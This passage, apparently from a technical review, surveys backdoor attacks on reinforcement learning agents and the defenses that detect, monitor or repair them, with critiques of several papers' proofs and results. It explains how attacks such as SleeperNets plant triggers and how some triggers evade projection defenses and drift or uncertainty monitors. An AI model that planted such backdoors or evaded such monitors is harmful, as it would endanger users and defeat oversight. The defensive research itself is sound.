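where the bonus B is +1,000 if the agent collapses and −1,000 if it doesn't. The waiting period is necessary because a triggered agent takes time to fail.

For humanoids, a collapse means falling over. Ants are more stable, so Guo and colleagues set a threshold for them. They play the suspect agent against a motionless opponent 500 times and record its total loss (its negated reward) in each game. A higher loss counts as a collapse if its anomaly index relative to those 500 losses is at least 4. Neural Cleanse uses the same index to compare labels, but here it compares games, so it also works when actions are continuous.

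Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of robot and game. Besides BackdooRL, they included variants that stand still or move at random once triggered. They repeated the search from 500 random starting conditions and flagged an agent if any search succeeded. This method classified every agent correctly within 2,500 training rounds, or about six hours on one graphics card.

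Individual searches were less reliable, with as few as 11.6% finding a trigger for ants and 36.6% for humanoids after 2,000 rounds. Guo and colleagues also report that three starting conditions were enough to detect all the backdoors. But at a success rate of 11.6%, three independent searches would find a trigger only 31% of the time, and a defender would need 38 searches to reach 99%. The low rates probably come from the weaker variants, which a defender can't rule out in advance.

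To repair the agent, PolicyCleanse takes games in which the recovered moves made the agent fail and replaces the agent's actions with ones that lead to a higher return. It then trains the agent to imitate these corrected games, mixed with normal ones. In every game, the repaired agents' win rate against the trigger was at least three percentage points higher than that of fine-tuned agents. A three-point gain is weak evidence of a complete repair, since fine-tuning had left a win rate of only 5.0% in one of Wang and colleagues' tests.

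### Backdoor or ordinary weakness?

As with the natural backdoors in code models, an agent's collapse doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In an earlier attack, an opponent learns to beat a fixed agent by exploiting its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues adapted their fast-losing policy from that attack, and PolicyCleanse trains its opponent in much the same way.

Guo and colleagues argue that their method finds something different. Their opponent stops acting after a few moves, and an agent counts as backdoored only if it keeps failing after that, which none of the clean agents did. For humanoids, the recovered moves were also closer to the real trigger than to normal play.

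This evidence comes from well-trained clean agents. A clean but clumsy humanoid that falls after an unexpected push would also fail the test. An opponent's unusual moves don't prove that the agent has a backdoor either, because an opponent exploiting an ordinary weakness may also play strangely. In Sumo, the backdoored agents often fell when the opponent did anything unfamiliar, even if the opponent was untrained. Guo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, so in Sumo the test may be detecting a side effect of the attacker's training more than the trigger itself.

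### BIRD: following the agent's own expectations

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a trace that false rewards leave in the agent. Many agents include a value network, which estimates the expected return from a state or an action. If the attacker rewarded the agent for responding to the trigger, this network should assign high values to triggered states, even though responding to the trigger loses the game.

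BIRD therefore searches for a change Δ to the observation that raises the agent's expectations. If π is the policy and Q(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in state s, it maximises the average over many states of

Q(s + Δ, π(s + Δ)) − λ₁ · size(Δ) − λ₂ · roughness(Δ)

The penalties favour small, dense patches over scattered noise. The defender then runs the agent with and without the recovered pattern and computes

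φ = (real return with Δ − real return without Δ) / largest possible difference

On a clean agent, the pattern should improve play or have no effect. BIRD flags the agent if φ is −0.9 or lower. The test requires the policy and value networks and a clean environment to run the agent in.

Chen and colleagues tested BIRD on five backdoored and five clean agents in each of nine settings. Its F1 score was 1.0 for a team of units in a version of StarCraft and 0.909, with one false alarm, in the Atari game Qbert. In You Shall Not Pass it was 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten agents. One possible reason for the low score is that BackdooRL trains its victim by imitation, without false rewards that would teach the value network to favour the trigger. The trigger also lowered the win rate there by only 36 percentage points, while BIRD's threshold requires a loss of 90% of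 the possible range.

Retraining the agent on the recovered pattern often left the real trigger working. BIRD therefore starts by resetting the 10 to 30 neurons that the pattern activates most, on the theory that the real trigger uses many of the same neurons. It then retrains the agent with the true rewards while limiting how far its behaviour on clean states can change. In Qbert, the average score with the trigger present was 12,694 after this repair and zero when the reset was skipped.

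The table shows average scores for Atari games and win rates for the others.

| Game | Trigger, before | Trigger, fine-tuned | Trigger, BIRD | No trigger, before | No trigger, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 8 | 11 | 269 | 298 | 320 |
| Space Invaders | 19 | 21 | 543 | 610 | 529 |
| Qbert | 150 | 173 | 12,694 | 13,488 | 13,389 |
| StarCraft team | 1.3% | 5.3% | 90.7% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
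| You Shall Not Pass | 16.5% | 18.4% | 46.7% | 52.8% | 48.2% |

Later tests in *BehaviorGuard* (2026), which presents a competing defense, support these results. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents repaired by BIRD scored 1,684 in the clean environment and 1,631 in the poisoned one, close to the original agent's 1,663.

### SHINE: working back from failures

BIRD needs a clean environment, which may be hard to build for something like a self-driving car. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) needs only the environment where the agent already operates, and where the attacker may be showing it the trigger. SHINE therefore acts after an attack has done some damage.

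SHINE starts with records of episodes, some of which ended in failure. It uses an existing explanation method, EDGE, which learns to predict each episode's outcome and identifies the steps that mattered most. In the failed episodes, these are the steps most likely to contain the trigger. SHINE then hides as much of the observation at those steps as it can without changing the agent's actions. If the agent still makes the same bad move when it sees only a small patch in the corner, that patch is probably the trigger. When the trigger is an opponent's behaviour, the numbers left visible in the observation should be those that describe the opponent's moves.

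SHINE next retrains the agent in the same environment, using the recovered trigger to tell which states are clean. Yuan and colleagues offer guarantees that the retrained agent should do at least as well as before in the operating environment, and that its return in a clean environment should change by only a limited amount. They measure the change in behaviour with the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability.

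The guarantee of improvement uses a known lower bound on the new policy's return. For an unchanged policy, the bound equals the old return, so a policy that maximises it can't do worse. For the clean environment, let η(π) be the return of the original policy π and η(π̂) that of the retrained policy π̂. Yuan and colleagues state that

|η(π) − η(π̂)| ≤ C · max KL(π, π̂)

where the maximum is over clean states and C is a constant. But this can't hold for small changes. Consider a one-step game in which action A pays 1 and action B pays 0. If the original policy chooses A half the time and the new one 51% of the time, the returns differ by 0.01, while the KL divergence is about 0.0002. C must then be at least 50. If the new policy chooses A 50.1% of the time, C must be at least 500, so no constant works. A bound that uses the square root of the divergence avoids this problem and still limits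 the harm, though less tightly.

The guarantees also don't prove that the backdoor is gone. They apply to an ideal optimisation, but the actual algorithm limits the average divergence rather than the maximum and may misidentify some clean states.

The experimental results are stronger. In the table, "operating" means the trigger appears some of the time, and "retrained" means ordinary retraining in that environment.

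| Game | Operating, before | Operating, retrained | Operating, SHINE | Clean, before | Clean, retrained | Clean, SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| Space Invaders | 108 | 639 | 833 | 685 | 723 | 835 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% | 27.8% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 38.4% | 49.5% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 51.0% | 52.9% |

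SHINE hardly changed the performance of clean agents, so a user could apply it without first deciding whether an agent has a backdoor. In Pong, SHINE repaired the agent nearly as well with 20 failed and 180 successful episodes as with five times as many. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours and retraining took five.

### Attacks beyond the original tests

The three defenses need different access, and their main tests cover only a few attacks.

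| Defense | Access | Main attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | An environment in which to play against the agent; its weights for repair | BackdooRL and variants |
| BIRD | A clean environment, the policy and value networks | TrojDRL, BackdooRL, an attack on cooperating teams |
| SHINE | The operating environment with some failed episodes, the policy network | The same three as BIRD |

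*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) showed that TrojDRL's fixed rewards can fail to implant a backdoor. Suppose an attacker gives a car 1 point for braking when the trigger appears and −1 for anything else, but driving on earns 10 points later. Driving on still earns 9 points in total, so the car learns to ignore the trigger. The paper also proved that in some environments no fixed reward works, however large.

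SleeperNets waits until a training episode ends, estimates the future return V̂ that followed each poisoned step, and changes the reward at that step to

±c − αγV̂

The sign is positive if the agent took the target action, and α controls how much of the future return the attack cancels. With full cancellation, braking is worth 1 and driving on is worth −1. SleeperNets also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that reaching a state with the trigger is worth the same as reaching it without the trigger. In an idealised version of the attack, the best policy for the altered rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present and otherwise performs as well as possible.

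SleeperNets had a 100% attack success rate in all six environments tested. TrojDRL's success rate, without control over the agent's actions during training, ranged from 57.2% in highway merging to 99.8% in Breakout. Agents backdoored with SleeperNets kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. The attacker needs access to the computer on which the agent trains.

Rathbun and colleagues didn't test any defenses against the SleeperNets attack. They suggest isolating the training system and scanning for unusual rewards, since the attack may have to change some rewards by a large amount. PolicyCleanse and BIRD predate SleeperNets, and Yuan and colleagues didn't include it in their tests of SHINE.

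SleeperNets might defeat BIRD's search, which looks for patterns that raise the agent's expected return. In the idealised version of SleeperNets, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action, so it is never above 1, even if the same state without the trigger is worth 100. The search would then move away from the trigger. A large c would make triggered states look valuable again, so whether the search fails may depend on the attacker's settings.

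All three defenses also rely on the trigger causing a large loss of reward. Some harmful actions cause no such loss. For example, a delivery robot could photograph a building on its way and still deliver every parcel on time. Yuan and colleagues argue that an attack without a large loss of reward has failed and matters little, but SleeperNets is designed to make the agent take a chosen action whatever the effect on its return.

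*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes two attacks that challenge other assumptions. InfrectroRL edits a finished agent's weights without any training data, so it may not leave the traces of false rewards that BIRD looks for. TrojanentRL hides in a component of the training software and survives complete retraining of the agent. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) identifies that component as the buffer that stores the agent's experience. A defender who repairs the agent with the same software could therefore reintroduce the backdoor.

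## How can triggered behaviour be caught while an agent acts?

BIRD and SHINE repair a backdoored agent by retraining it, which many users don't have the resources to do. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who downloads a driving policy and can test the car for a few days in an enclosed facility but can't train a policy of their own. This user has to leave the agent as it is and check what it sees or does at every step.

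The check has to catch triggered behaviour within a few steps. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, found that backdoored agents usually needed at least seven consecutive malicious steps to fail in Atari games, and at least ten in games between simulated robots. Monitoring rewards isn't enough, because a malicious action can earn a high reward at first. In an example by Bharti and colleagues, the trigger makes the agent take an immediate reward of 1 and miss a path worth 99 in total when the discount factor is 0.99.

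### Projecting each observation

Bharti and colleagues' defense changes what the agent sees. An observation s is a list of D numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel. The defender records observations in an environment without triggers, subtracts their average and finds the directions in which they vary most. The top d directions, u₁ to u_d, span the "safe subspace". At every step, the agent then acts on the projection

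Proj(s) = (u₁ · s) u₁ + … + (u_d · s) u_d

Suppose an observation has two numbers, and in clean play the first varies between −3 and 3 while the second is always 0. The safe subspace is then the horizontal axis. If the attacker adds 4 to the second number, (2, 0) becomes (2, 4), and the projection restores (2, 0). If the attacker adds 4 to the first number instead, (2, 0) becomes (6, 0). The projection leaves this unchanged, even though 6 is outside the clean range, because it removes changes based only on their direction, not their size.

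Bharti and colleagues prove that the return under attack falls short of the best possible return by at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how sharply the policy's choices can change with the observation. Each λ is the variance of clean observations along a discarded direction, so the first term is the cost of discarding real information. The second, ε, is the error from estimating the subspace, and it shrinks as the defender collects more clean data. The guarantee holds with high probability if the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, the triggered observations are limited in average size and the policy is optimal when no trigger is present.

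The bound is often too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no return can exceed 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The bound is therefore informative only if L times the square root is below 0.01.

Bharti and colleagues tested the projection on two Atari games with backdoors planted by false rewards, as in TrojDRL. In Boxing, the agent read 32 numbers from the game's memory, and the trigger changed one that was always zero in clean play. In Breakout, the trigger was a small square in a corner of the screen. With enough clean data, the projection restored the agent's normal score in both games. Keeping too few or too many directions lowered the score, and the right number was about 24 of 32 in Boxing and 20,000 of 28,224 in Breakout.

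### Triggers inside the safe subspace

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated the projection in Breakout with a trigger that looks like part of the game, a tile missing where the rules wouldn't allow a gap. Tiles disappear in normal play, so the safe subspace has to include such changes. The projection left the gap visible, and the agent's score did not recover however much clean data they used.

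In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a trigger has to lie outside the subspace. Their agent controls part of a mobile network and sees 160 numbers: eight signals, such as data rate and error rate, over 20 steps. When they confined the triggers to directions outside the subspace, the projection recovered all of the lost return for four attacks, which is close to what the algebra guarantees. They then let the triggers alter the signals freely.

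| Attack | Share of the trigger outside the subspace | Return recovered, projection | Return recovered, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The share is the length of the part of the trigger outside the subspace divided by the trigger's total length. In the two-number example, a trigger of (3, 4) would have a share of 4/5, or 80%. BadRL poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most, and Q-Incept inserts false records into the agent's stored experience.

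The autoencoder in the last column is a network trained to reproduce clean observations. It can learn curved patterns, such as two signals that always rise together up to a limit, while a projection can only keep or discard whole directions. The autoencoder takes more work to set up, but these results suggest it is the better choice when the attacker can alter signals the agent relies on.

Both methods need clean data. When 10% of the observations used to find the subspace contained BadRL's trigger, the recovered return fell from 99.9% to zero.

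### Reading the network's activity

A missing tile may look normal on the screen but still produce unusual activity in a network trained to respond to it. Vyas and colleagues tested this in LavaWorld, a grid where the agent has to find a gap in a wall of lava. Their trigger is three extra lava squares that form a cross with the wall. When the agent sees the cross, it walks into the lava.

The detector needs white-box access. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and calculates each neuron's range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. About 4% of ordinary values fall outside these ranges, or two to three neurons at a typical step, so the detector raises an alarm only when the number of neurons outside their range exceeds a threshold. It caught 92% of episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones.

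Vyas and colleagues chose these settings from 720 combinations after seeing how each performed on triggered episodes, which a real defender can't do. They also compared the network's activity when the trigger was visible with its activity when the goal was visible. Any two different observations should produce some difference in activity, so this comparison doesn't show that the backdoor caused it. A clean agent might react just as unusually to a rare arrangement of lava. The study measured only detection, not the agent's return after a defense is applied. Its detection rates apply to whole episodes, but a warning has to come before the agent steps into the lava.

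### Drift in the choice of actions

BehaviorGuard examines the agent's output. From clean episodes, it calculates the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the agent gives to each action k. If the probability at the current step is pₖ, the drift score is

½ Σₖ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

Suppose the three actions in a game have average probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 scores 0.75. If a trigger changes them to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the score is 18.75.

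BehaviorGuard marks a step as abnormal if its score is above the 95th percentile for clean play. After five abnormal steps in a row, it replaces the agent's action half of the time with the action the agent most often took at the same point in clean episodes.

The table shows average scores from the tests in *BehaviorGuard*, which used TrojDRL and also included Bharti and colleagues' projection.

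| Game | No trigger, undefended | No trigger, projection | No trigger, BehaviorGuard | Trigger, undefended | Trigger, projection | Trigger, BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 465 | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 775 | 114 | 429 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 1,673 | 141 | 825 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | – | 18.5 | 2.1 | – | 18.2 |

The projection did much worse here than in Bharti and colleagues' own Breakout test, possibly because it had too little clean data. In the paper's timing test, the projection learned from ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 observations, while Bharti and colleagues used 32,768 in one Breakout test.

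BehaviorGuard's own results are surprisingly good. In Breakout, the defended agent scored 518 under attack, while the undefended agent scored 445 without an attack. The reference action depends only on the time since the start of the episode, not on where the ball is, so it is hard to see why it would improve on normal play. The paper's only explanation is a brief suggestion that the correction has a regularising effect.

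The drift score also does not account for what the agent sees. If an agent is always certain of its choice, giving one action a probability of 1, and takes each of three actions equally often, its score is 1.5 at every step, whether the action is sensible or malicious. Detection therefore depends on the backdoor making the agent more or less certain than usual, or on the target action being rare. An attacker could try to avoid both, and the paper leaves attacks designed to minimise drift to future work.

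In two-player games with BackdooRL, the detector also measures how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 88% to 92% of triggered cases, compared with 45% to 52% without this addition. In the game You Shall Not Pass, the defense raised the win rate under attack from 18.3% to 47.8%, close to the normal 48.7%. But the robots in these games have continuous actions, while the published formula needs a separate probability for each action. The paper lists continuous actions as future work, so it is unclear how the drift scores were calculated.

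### Uncertainty without access to the weights

PolicyGuard needs neither the agent's weights nor its action probabilities. It observes only states and the actions taken, and flags steps that differ from clean play. It measures the difference with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. After one exact example, the variance of its prediction at a distance r is

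1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how far the example's influence reaches. The variance is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. PolicyGuard learns from 20,000 clean episodes, with a second network that turns the sequence of states and actions into points the Gaussian process can compare.

This network takes a complete episode as input, but at run time the episode is unfinished. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded episodes, calculates the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

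Guo and Huang try to prove that triggered steps have higher variance on average. Their proof assumes that a triggered step lies farther than a clean one from every reference point in the model, which is most of what needs proving. Even with that assumption, the conclusion doesn't always follow, because a point can be farther from every reference point and still have lower variance. For example, if two noise-free reference points are 0.46ℓ apart, a point on the line through them, 1.00ℓ from one and 1.46ℓ from the other, has a variance of 0.42, while a point off to the side, 0.99ℓ from each, has a variance of 0.60.

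The experimental evidence is better. PolicyGuard had an average AUROC of 0.856 against TrojDRL on three Atari games and 0.859 against BackdooRL on four two-player games. STRIP did better on Atari, with 0.900, but it needs the agent's action probabilities. Guo and Huang also tested a backdoor written as an ordinary "if" statement, which switches to a separate losing policy when it detects the trigger. Against this backdoor, STRIP and PolicyCleanse did no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 and 0.878.

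Two adaptive attacks had little success. In the first, the attacker chose malicious actions with normal uncertainty, but the agent learned the backdoor only when more than 40% of the training was poisoned. At that level, the agent played badly without the trigger, and its uncertainty under attack rose again. In the second, the attacker optimised a trigger patch to look normal to the detector, but the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.837 in Breakout.

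PolicyGuard only detects triggered behaviour, so there is no return after defense to report. Its accuracy dropped sharply when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the observations, which could be a problem for robots with imperfect sensors.

### Ten false alarms per episode

A detector that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. With a false positive rate of 1% per step, an episode of 1,000 clean steps produces an average of ten false alarms. If the errors are independent, only about one such episode in 23,000 has no false alarms. For 95% of these episodes to have none, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, or one step in 19,500.

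Uddin and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of clean observations, which gives a false alarm rate of 1% by design. Controllers of this type act every 10 milliseconds to one second, so the system would give a false alarm between 36 times an hour and once a second. Against Q-Incept, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

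Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms, but less than it would if steps were independent, because consecutive steps in a game are similar. BehaviorGuard marks 5% of clean steps as abnormal. If an abnormal step has an 80% chance of being followed by another, BehaviorGuard would see five in a row, and be ready to intervene, at about 20 steps per clean episode of 1,000 steps. With independent steps, this would happen about once in 3,200 episodes.

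Waiting also leaves the first malicious steps uncorrected. BehaviorGuard can't intervene until the fifth abnormal step, and from then on it has only a 50% chance of intervening at each step. If an agent fails after seven malicious steps, there is a one in eight chance that BehaviorGuard corrects none of the last three.

### What should the agent do after an alarm?

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. False alarms do less harm with the projection, because it cleans every observation whether or not there is an alarm. The alarm can just notify an engineer, so a false one doesn't change what the agent does. BehaviorGuard's corrections also do little harm in Atari games, where scores without a trigger didn't suffer. An occasional odd move rarely matters in those games, but one by a car in traffic could cause an accident.

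Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action, but what is safe depends on the situation. A car can often slow down safely, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall. The default can even be the action the attacker wants. In Bharti and colleagues' Breakout attack, the target action was to stay still, so a defense that stopped the agent after each alarm would make it lose the game.

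Vyas and colleagues propose handing control to a person. This could work for a slow task with few alarms, but a network controller that acts every 10 milliseconds takes ten steps in a tenth of a second, leaving a person little time to react. A person who must answer ten false alarms per episode may also stop taking them seriously.

If a simulator is available, the agent can plan its next moves instead. In Plan2Cleanse, Chen and colleagues first search for sequences of an opponent's moves that make the agent fail. When the opponent later makes similar moves, the defense simulates a few steps ahead and picks a safer action. This raised the agent's win rate in a humanoid game from 35% to 53% without changing the agent itself. Planning uses the current state, so it should do less harm after a false alarm than a fixed reference action would. However, it takes more computation and needs a reasonably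 accurate simulator.

An attacker can also exploit the defense's response. If a delivery robot stops whenever its detector raises an alarm, anyone can stop it by showing it something unusual enough, even if the robot has no backdoor.
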